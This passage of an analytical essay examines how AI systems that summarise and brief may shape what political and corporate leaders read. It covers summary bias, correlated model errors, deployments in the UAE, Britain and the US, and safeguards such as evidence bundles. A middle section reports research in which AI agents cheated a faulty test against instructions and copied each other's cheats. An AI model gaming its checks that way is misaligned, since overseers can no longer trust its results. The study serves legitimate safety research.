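- **Tone.** Xia and colleagues found that 56 percent of angry articles received less angry summaries. This may make the news easier to read, but if a foreign minister has sent a furious letter, the fury may be what the leader most needs to know about.
- **Politics.** The browsers toned down 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans and only 23 percent of unfavourable ones. Xia and colleagues think that this may simply reflect how the articles express their stance.
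- **Certainty.** Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that AI summaries were twice as likely as the original abstracts to state a general conclusion, when the alternative was one restricted to what the study had examined.
- **Framing.** In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models tested changed the framing of about 15 percent of product reviews, for instance from positive to neutral. One small model did so in 34.5 percent of cases.

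The models in the last study are old, and newer ones may do better. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models with human writers and found that the AI news summaries often contained more framing than the human ones, especially on science and public health.

### How summaries affect readers

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the median of the no-summary group to about its 60th percentile.

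The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed benefits had no detectable effect on either, but they changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic than among people who knew a lot. Knowing more about the topic did not similarly weaken the effect of summaries that stressed harms.

Readers in that experiment could see search results but not the full set of originals behind the summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people both AI summaries of product reviews and reviews by users. The summaries still influenced their opinions, negative ones more than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the users' reviews, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. A leader who insists on seeing some of the original papers may similarly overestimate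 how much this corrects for the summary's influence.

### How many independent sources several models are worth

A leader who distrusts one AI system could ask three, from three companies. This helps only if the three make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

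Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. They used a standard formula for how much independent evidence *n* sources provide when the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The correlation *ρ* among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56, so the three together are worth about 1.4 independent judges. The same formula applies to the correlations that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports for small models estimating quantities.

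| Sources | *ρ* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 11 judges, 6 leading and 5 weaker | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 30 answers from a single small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The last row suggests how little an office would gain by having 30 instances of one model answer the same question.

The leader is still better off with the leading models, even though their errors are more correlated than those of the weaker ones. The three leading models were each right about 92 percent of the time, and the weaker ones about 66 percent. By the earlier formula for two readers' errors, two leading models would both be wrong in about 5 percent of cases. Two weaker models would both be wrong in about 16 percent, despite a correlation of only 0.20 between their errors. But it would be a mistake to treat agreement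 among the three leading models as if three separate departments had reached the same conclusion.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent a correct answer was outvoted, much as a free source can be when several controlled ones contradict it.

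Average correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2 percent of them. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent represents 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The highest correlation between different companies' models comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. That number probably overstates what the models have in common, because two forecasters who both say 50 percent will make the same error whatever happens, even if they share no sources of information.

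### Similar ideas

Different models may also come up with the same ideas when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Many answered that time is a river. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2.

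In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this is the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed that mark two or three times as often, so some real sameness remains. In their own test, 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time still mentioned a river, but the rest were varied, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. They also point out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. If a policy office wants five different options, it is probably worth asking for different ones before concluding that AI can't supply them.

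*AI–AI bias* reports that when models chose which film to recommend from plot summaries, they preferred films whose summaries were written by a model. An AI gatekeeper with the same preference would favour departments that draft their memos with AI, without anyone intending it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI instances that work together can also pick up faults from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty automatic test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could only accept the failure or report the faulty test.

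In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

In another experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, but 34 percent of the agents who saw the cheat in the shared record went on to cheat. They may have copied it because it showed them how to pass a test they could not pass honestly.

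When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12 percent instead of reaching 30 percent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. In a smaller experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on their next problem, but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes.

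Instances that prepare briefings could pick up bad habits in a similar way, such as summarising a long report from only its opening pages. Vaid tested only programming, where a faulty test gave agents a strong reason to cheat. An office might give its AI a similar reason if it scored summaries automatically, for example by checking for certain keywords.

### Slants that nobody chose

Fisher and colleagues told some of their models to be biased, but their neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on topics such as multifamily housing, without being instructed to. The browsers that toned down praise of Republicans may not have been instructed to do so either. A slant of either kind, instructed or not, can reach every briefing that a system writes.

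Deliberate steering and unintended bias differ in how a leader might discover them. Someone who steers an AI adviser deliberately has to instruct or train it, which may leave a record, and a rival company's model would probably not share the slant. With an unintended bias, there is no instruction to find, and if other companies' models share the bias, asking them will seem to confirm the briefing. The leader would have to compare the briefing with the original papers or ask someone who knows the subject independently. But an unintended bias pushes in the same direction whatever is at stake, while someone steering deliberately can wait for the decision that matters.

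Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice" if many people consult similar systems (*The social consequences of AI delegation*, 2026). They don't think it is inevitable, since people ask different questions, companies can personalise their models, and users can have one system challenge another. They also note that most research on AI advice in everyday life measures what people intend or report rather than whether they rely on it for important decisions.

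### From paid volunteers to a leader's office

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online. Officials usually know more about the issues they decide, which should make them harder to steer, but knowledge helped only a little in the 2026 persuasion experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

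Spiro studied whether AI had influenced experienced forecasters, who are perhaps more like a leader's expert staff. After ChatGPT's release, their forecasts on 179 questions moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but no more than you would expect if they were simply learning what was actually going to happen. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models' predictions.

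The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Fisher's participants averaged five exchanges with the model. But a leader might read the same adviser's work every morning for years. Over that time the effects could build up, as in Oberman's model, or the leader could learn the adviser's slant and correct for it, as Pfiffner thinks Bush did with Sununu. These experiments were too short to show which is more likely.

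Participants also decided alone, usually without the original documents, while a leader can ask colleagues who disagree. On the other hand, an average shift of 5 or 10 points on a 100-point scale changes a decision only if the person was close to undecided. Leaders may be in that position more often than most people, because their subordinates settle the easy questions and pass the hard ones up to them.

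## Governments and companies where AI briefs the leadership

Several governments and companies already use AI to prepare some of what their leaders read. Much of the public information about these systems comes from the organisations that run them, and it covers the systems' purposes much better than how far leaders rely on them.

### The Emirati cabinet's AI adviser

The United Arab Emirates probably has the most ambitious plan. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, it would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence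 System* now describes the system as a member of those boards.

On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system with a more specific purpose. Its 32 AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet and compare it with practice in other countries. They make recommendations from an approved set of sources and follow up on decisions around the clock, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system will also link new topics to past cabinet decisions and give a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The September announcement doesn't name the underlying model or explain how the Advisor relates to the National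 AI System.

The same Advisor also serves the ministerial council, now renamed the AI and Development Council. The council reviews policies, laws and strategies submitted by federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. The same system can therefore advise on a proposal twice, first when the council screens it and again when the cabinet decides. Ministers might treat the council's approval as a second opinion even if much of the analysis behind it came from the same system.

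AI may soon help write the proposals too. On 25 November the cabinet unveiled a platform called FedAI, which it hopes will help build the "fastest, most efficient government" (The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026)). Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI* describes it as the main technical infrastructure for a plan to convert half of federal government operations to AI agents within two years. Fifty federal bodies began building their own agents in June. If those agents draft proposals, AI will help write, screen and advise on the same proposals. But agents on a shared platform may still run on different models, and the fifty bodies may give them quite different instructions.

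The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's seven emirates, first used an AI agent platform in a meeting in September, and that AI tools shaped the council's discussion of public programmes.

Such a system shapes more of a minister's information when the minister reads less of everything else. Suppose each agenda item comes with a 5,000-word ministry paper and a 500-word AI recommendation. A minister who reads both in full gets about 9 percent of the words from the AI. That share rises to 50 percent if the minister reads the recommendation and only the first 500 words of the paper, and to 100 percent if the minister reads only the recommendation.

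Whoever approves the list of sources has another kind of control, because they can keep a source from all 32 advisors by leaving it off, which takes no more effort than refusing an appointment. The list might also protect ministers from unreliable material, and they could check what it leaves out if the government showed them the list.

### Chatbots for officials in Britain, Switzerland and Germany

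Britain's Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants, worked on a smaller scale. It could research a question, summarise documents and set out information as a cabinet note. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, it had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, who sent 30,000 messages a week. That is about five messages per user, or one each working day. One system served thousands of officials, but they chose when to use it, and most of what they read probably never went through it.

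By October 2025 the government was winding Redbox down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Using several suppliers leaves British ministers somewhat less exposed to a single system's mistakes, but the gain is limited because leading models from different companies share many of their errors.

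Switzerland has a similar tool called GovGPT, which uses Meta's Llama model, and the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg have their own. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

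Wildberger's chatbot rewords his own material, so it doesn't stand between him and his officials. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that it can still affect his decisions. Officials see the ideas it offers only if he passes them on. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister.

Even a chatbot that serves everyone may give each reader a different answer. In small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked models for the kind of policy advice an official might want for a particular politician. One prompt asked for an evidence-based answer, but swapping a prominent Social Democrat for a prominent Christian Democrat reversed which policy the model presented as best supported by the evidence. Other tests showed no such reversal. Some official guidance advises civil servants to tell the chatbot whom a briefing is for,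 which could make this problem more common. Two rival ministers using the same system might then each receive a briefing that agrees with them.

AlgorithmWatch also discusses the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch admits it can't prove officials got the formula from a chatbot, and the formula is simple enough that they could have come up with it themselves.

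### American agencies

American agencies also use AI further from the final decision than in these examples, on material that no human adviser to the president could get through. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes Project Maven, a Defense Department programme for analysing video that lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. It also describes FBI algorithms that rate the threat level and credibility of thousands of calls a day to the bureau's tip line. If an algorithm wrongly rates a call as harmless, the call may go no further, and the president's staff would have no reason to ask about it.

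The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to read what ordinary federal employees wrote. Early in 2025 it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort their replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It then asked employees to describe what they had accomplished each week and used AI to assess whether their work was critical to their agency's mission.

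Suppose that two million employees each sent a central office 100 words about their work. One person would need about 14,000 hours to read it all, while Claude Fable 5.2 could do it for about $2,100. The office could then hear from staff at the bottom without relying on the managers in between, who might have softened or withheld what they said. But employees who know that their jobs may depend on an AI system's reading have a strong incentive to describe their work as vital. The office may learn less about the agencies from these replies than it would have from an honest manager.

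### Chief executives' own agents

A leader can also use AI to get around subordinates. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been experimenting with a personal AI agent. In *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, Uzzi (2026) accepts that AI can remove costly bottlenecks but warns that leaders risk losing dissent and competing views. The technology may not yet do all that Zuckerberg wants. In *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, Wheatley (2026) reports that he found Meta's work on AI agents slower than he had hoped.

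DiNapoli (2026) writes in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that other chief executives use AI as a "thought partner" to look for risks and test their strategies. He cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would let AI advice override a decision they had already planned, and 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The executives were predicting their own behavior, and SAP sells AI software to companies like theirs.

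The earlier calculation with five sources shows when such an agent would help. If a gatekeeper has an 80 percent chance of controlling each source, the leader has a 67 percent chance of at least one free source. Adding an AI agent that the gatekeeper is equally likely to control raises this to 74 percent. If the leader then stops listening to three of the original five, the chance falls to 49 percent. Uzzi's warning therefore matters most for leaders who use an agent in place of colleagues. A leader still gains from using one to check what colleagues say, by searching the files for the objection a memo left out.

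A search helps only if the leader knows what to ask and the agent can reach the right files. Someone also has to decide which files the agent can reach, and a leader who no longer deals with a chief of staff may come to depend on that person instead, in much the same way.

### Extending a president's reach

Rozenshtein's main argument is about the power AI could give a president. He thinks the limits on presidential control over the executive branch have always been practical. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, and officials can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and that nothing would happen.

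Rozenshtein imagines a model that has learned the president's preferences from speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check that memos, agendas and recommendations matched what the president would want. He estimates that even presidents who love detail have been able to handle only 20 or 30 major issues. The model would let a president have an "opinion" on everything, down to permits for building on wetlands and labels for organic food.

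Truman was describing control loss. In the earlier example, an instruction that lost 10 percent at each of six layers arrived with 53 percent intact. If every official consulted the same model, and it captured 90 percent of what the president wanted, each of them would receive that 90 percent.

But a president who has never thought about wetlands permits has no preference for the model to learn, so the model has to extrapolate. Whoever chooses its training material and writes its instructions could then decide thousands of minor questions in the president's name. Rozenshtein suggests that the president check a few of the model's decisions from time to time to keep it accurate. This would probably expose widespread slanting but miss a slant on a few issues. If someone slanted ten of 10,000 decisions and the president reviewed 250 at random, the president would have a 22 percent chance of seeing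 at least one of the ten.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the bigger change will come from information moving up to a single model in the Oval Office. In his design, the president uses one interface, the hub, which connects to separate agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. There could be one agent for each department or one for each function, such as briefings, legal analysis and looking for flaws in plans. He expects presidents to adopt something like this because their subordinates and company executives will already be using AI.

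In DiNapoli's example, John F. Kennedy could have asked such a model for advice during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his advisers. Used this way, the model is an additional channel and could reveal something the advisers had overlooked or withheld. DiNapoli would keep each agent's data separate so that one agent's invented facts don't spread to the others. This gives less protection at the hub, where the president sees everything through one interface. If the agents are also instances of the same model, they may make the same mistake even without exchanging data.

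Both proposals would give the president more power over the government, but they could also give the people who run the model more power over the president. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the president keeps other sources of information. Neither Rozenshtein nor DiNapoli claims such a system exists. DiNapoli also asks whether the Constitution allows a president simply to defer to one.

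### Niu's "Chancellor Trap"

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that leaders could lose power to AI gradually, without a dramatic takeover. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information and so to govern in practice. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's division between formal and real authority. Chinese emperors had the final say on everything but could not read all the reports and petitions their officials sent. The people who sorted the documents and drafted the replies therefore gained lasting influence, though the emperors' formal powers stayed the same.

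In one of Niu's examples, Tang dynasty emperors began sending urgent military orders through palace eunuchs after a major rebellion in the eighth century, because the regular civil service was too slow. The eunuchs started as messengers but over time gained the power to put some reports ahead of others. This let them decide which problems the emperor treated as urgent, often without needing to falsify anything.

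The Qin dynasty chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and afterwards the whole court feared him.

These stories count against the idea that limited attention restrains advisers. The eunuchs had the same number of hours in the day as a White House staff secretary. Zhao Gao had made other officials afraid to tell the emperor what they knew, so he didn't have to read it himself. An adviser who can punish people for speaking up controls many sources with very little work.

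Niu thinks that AI systems which retrieve, rank, summarise and draft now hold the position these intermediaries once held. Approving a polished draft is much easier than reconstructing the evidence behind it, so leaders have good reason to depend on the system even when nobody deceives them. Niu uses the dynasties to illustrate this mechanism, and a historical analogy can't show how often it occurs.

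### The country panel

Niu also tests one implication of the theory using 2016–2024 data from ten advanced industrial democracies. If digital administration absorbs failures before outsiders notice them, countries should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as their administrations become more digital.

The records of failures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents that the media or other public sources have reported. The measure of digital administration is the Online Service Index, the part of the United Nations' e-government index that covers how many public services are online and how sophisticated they are. It runs from 0 to 1. The main model is:

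chance of any recorded incident this year = country's baseline + *b* × last year's index + time trend

The model uses the country baselines to compare each country with itself over time, so lasting differences in law or culture can't produce the result. Niu also describes controls for income, urbanisation and high-technology exports, though the table of main results doesn't list them.

| Outcome | Explanatory measure | Estimate | Standard error | Country-years |
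|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |
| Share of workers with AI skills (log) | Human capital | +0.492 | 0.261 | 80 |

In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the next year. The estimate rests on only ten countries, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. In the logit model, which uses only the six countries with incidents in some years but not others, the same rise goes with a fall of almost half in the odds of a recorded incident. That would take a 50 percent chance down to about 35 percent.

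The third row shows no clear link between online services and the rate of incidents. Niu interprets this as the rate once at least one incident has become public, and concludes that digital administration affects whether failures become public but not how many do. That interpretation doesn't fit the table, because the model uses all 80 country-years, including at least six with no incidents. The six countries in the logit model must each have had at least one such year, or the model could not have used them.

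Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and treats the estimates as suggestive, which seems right. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so half of the annual values must be estimated or repeated. The straight-line time trend also can't capture a sudden change in reporting, such as one that might have followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

The results would also look the same if digital administrations were safer. Niu accepts this and points out that an administration that hides every failure has the same clean record as one that has none. Two scandals show that harm can build up while the record looks clean. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised welfare debts, many of them wrong, and the Dutch authorities wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. Both countries score very highly for digital government. But these cases are known because they eventually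 became scandals, and nobody hears about the errors that a good administration quietly fixes.

Niu's panel measures how visible AI failures are to the public, not how much power an adviser has. The index covers public services, and the database covers reported AI failures of many kinds, including those of private companies. A cabinet could start getting all its briefings from one AI system without changing either number. The study does give a reason not to take much comfort from the absence of scandals about AI briefings, since a slanted briefing is even less likely to reach the news than a wrong welfare bill.

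### Whether any system has near-total coverage

No single AI system has yet been shown to select or reword nearly everything that reaches a leader. The table shows how far each deployment seems to extend.

| System | Who receives its output | What can reach them without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet AI Advisor (UAE) | Ministers and a ministerial council | Conversations, news and any papers they read in full |
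| Redbox (UK, now replaced) | Over 6,000 civil servants | Everything they didn't put into it |
| Wildberger's chatbot use (Germany) | One minister | His ministry's papers and meetings |
| DOGE's email sorting (US) | A central cost-cutting team | Everything except the replies |

The Emirati system's design comes closest to full coverage, because it is meant to analyse every subject before the cabinet. Even if ministers read nothing else on those subjects, it would fully cover only cabinet business, and they would still talk to each other, their officials and their families. But that coverage could matter a great deal, because the cabinet makes many of the government's most important decisions.

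To find out how much an AI adviser shapes, an investigator would need several kinds of record:

- **What the system could read.** This means the list of approved sources, every change to it, and who made the change.
- **What it left out.** Niu proposes that systems keep a log of documents they retrieved but did not use. Without one, an investigator would have to search the files again and guess.
- **What the leader opened.** Logs could show whether a minister read the ministry's original paper or only the AI's recommendation, which in the earlier example is the difference between 9 and 100 percent.
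- **Who else used the same model.** If a ministry wrote its paper with the model that later assessed it, the paper is less independent than it looks.

DiNapoli thinks the US Presidential Records Act could already require some of a president's prompts and the model's answers to be preserved, and that Congress could make funding for such a model conditional on preserving them. A president might also claim executive privilege over them.

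Elsewhere, outsiders have had little success in getting leaders' prompts. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious". A log also helps only if the leader uses the official system, and it would omit an hour a day of chatbot use that a ministry doesn't count as official.

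## Ways to limit an AI adviser's reach on purpose

An AI adviser's coverage, unlike a human's, has a limit only if someone designs one and keeps it in place when it becomes inconvenient. Researchers have tested parts of several designs, mostly on people doing short tasks. None of the experiments below took place in a leader's office or measured coverage.

### Restricting what one system may read and write

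The most direct way to limit an AI adviser is to restrict its permissions. An office can let a system read trade papers but not defence papers, or let it write the leader's briefing but nobody else's. Software engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. Engineers can verify that a permission is enforced, as *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) points out, but nobody can verify in the same way that a staff secretary is an honest broker.

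Limits on an AI adviser's writing probably reduce its reach more, relative to the usefulness lost, than limits on its reading. In the earlier example of a leader whose visitors had read the same adviser's briefing, barring the system from briefing the visitors would halve its coverage without changing the papers the leader receives, though the visitors would need another source. Limits on reading make the system less useful, because a system that sees only the treasury's paper can't detect that a defence paper contradicts it.

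Permission limits can also fail, because an official may paste AI text into a memo that the rules treat as human work. *The Interface Is Downstream* can't show whether such limits improve decisions, because it describes an assistant built for one person and its pilot could not estimate performance.

### Different developers for different desks

A leader's office could give the treasury one developer's system and the defence ministry another's. A deliberate slant in one system would then not affect the other, and the leader might notice that the briefings disagree. The office would need extra contracts and security checks, and some desks may get a weaker model. The benefit is also smaller than it seems, because leading models from different companies share many errors.

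An office may do better to choose systems by how much their text patterns differ than by company name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space a compression program saved by processing two models' answers together, which shows how many patterns of text the models share. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. On a scale where zero is the level expected by chance, shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. It barely differed when the pairs were sorted by how similar their answers were in meaning. Even very different pairs shared some errors, however, and test questions are weak evidence of political slant.

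Microsoft already sells a version of the idea for a single reader. Its Model Council, which Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported on in March, sends the same question to GPT and Claude. Microsoft says the tool keeps both full reports and adds a summary comparing them. A leader who read only the summary would again depend on one text.

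The number of AI advisers a person consults also matters, as does how much they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones added no further improvement. People relied too much on panels that agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were simple decision trees chosen to give varied predictions, so chatbots from rival companies might agree more often and put more pressure on people to conform.

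Adding a second source could also make the original adviser exaggerate. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a decision maker who consults an AI gives less weight to an existing adviser. That adviser's best response includes pushing against what the AI is likely to recommend.

### Keeping some channels free of AI

Participants in a meeting need to form their views before they read an AI briefing, because banning AI from the meeting does little if everyone has already read the same one. Stanley (2024), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, makes this argument in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* about Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Stanley wants officers to give their account before they see the recording, because it can change what they remember. If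 AI writes the report from the recording, a court gets one piece of evidence and a summary of it instead of two pieces of evidence. A cabinet could apply the same rule by having ministers write down their positions before the briefing arrives.

The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 41,000 existing human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, to compare two procedures. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed the tie-breaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

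This supports independence, but it is poor evidence that independence protects people from a bad adviser. The separate procedure did about 10 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI.

People who had no AI are a better guide to what an AI-free channel would do. The study's estimates imply that they were about 5 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was wrong, and about 5.5 points less accurate when it was right. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so going without it would lower accuracy by about 3 points on average. On these figures, an AI-free channel improves accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about half the time. The channel could still help against an adviser that slants one subject, because the adviser could be wrong that often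 on that subject and still have an excellent record overall.

Human channels also bring human bias and delay. In one of the datasets, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 51.1 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A friend of the leader may be no better at judging a trade deal. The leader also has to want the channel, as George H. W. Bush wanted his post office box in Kennebunkport.

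### Giving the leader the originals

A leader with the original papers can check a summary against them. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a small version of this in two experiments with 90 people each. Some participants could point at a number in a chatbot's answer and see the steps that produced it. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. A leader would want this result but might not get it while doing other work, since the participants' only task was to judge claims.

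In ordinary use, people check less. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Among the chatbot answers that contained something checkable and received a reply, 31.9 percent invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of the answers. They may have checked others elsewhere, but the records would not show that. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), people using an ordinary chatbot with citations opened a median of two of the cited papers.

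Access to the originals also doesn't show a reader which parts of a summary to check. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes ChatGPT and NotebookLM because they link sentences to sources but don't mark the sentences most likely to be wrong. A leader has time to read only a few originals a day, so access will help most on the few decisions where the leader or an aide reads all of them.

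### Niu's four counter-measures

Niu argues that offices should deliberately put back some of the friction that AI removes, meaning steps that make approval slower or harder. Such friction is auditable if it leaves a record that someone else can inspect. Two American state laws on police reports each require part of this. According to the digital rights group EFF, Utah requires officers to certify that they have checked an AI-written report, which adds a step but doesn't record what the AI wrote. California requires departments to keep the AI's first draft. EFF had found that Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, saved neither its drafts nor the later edits.

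Niu proposes four measures but tests none of them. The first is a right to audit what the system left out. Each important output would come with an "evidence bundle" listing the documents the system used, those it found but excluded, and passages it cut for length. Each excluded document would carry a standard reason code, such as "redundant" or "too old", so a reviewer could see whether the system kept leaving out one kind of counter-argument. The bundle would not list documents the system never retrieved.

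In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested something close to an evidence bundle. They had 26 researchers edit AI-written text with two tools. One gave ordinary citations, and the other also marked unsupported claims and showed what the AI had omitted from its sources. The researchers trusted the AI less with the second tool but relied on its text just as much. They were short of time, as leaders are, so an evidence bundle may be more useful to an auditor than to a leader.

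Niu's second measure is a forced pause before the leader approves a high-stakes draft. The leader would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason. Niu doubts that competing companies would slow down voluntarily, and would put the requirement into government purchasing rules and regulation.

Trials of such pauses have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions led to less overreliance than "what if" questions did, but neither kind, alone or combined, reduced it significantly compared with no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback. *It Matters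 How You Say It* (2026) cites studies in which selective friction reduced overreliance without much loss of accuracy, and warns that poorly targeted friction only frustrates people. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that forced checks make automation bias worse, and that doctors can develop "alert fatigue".

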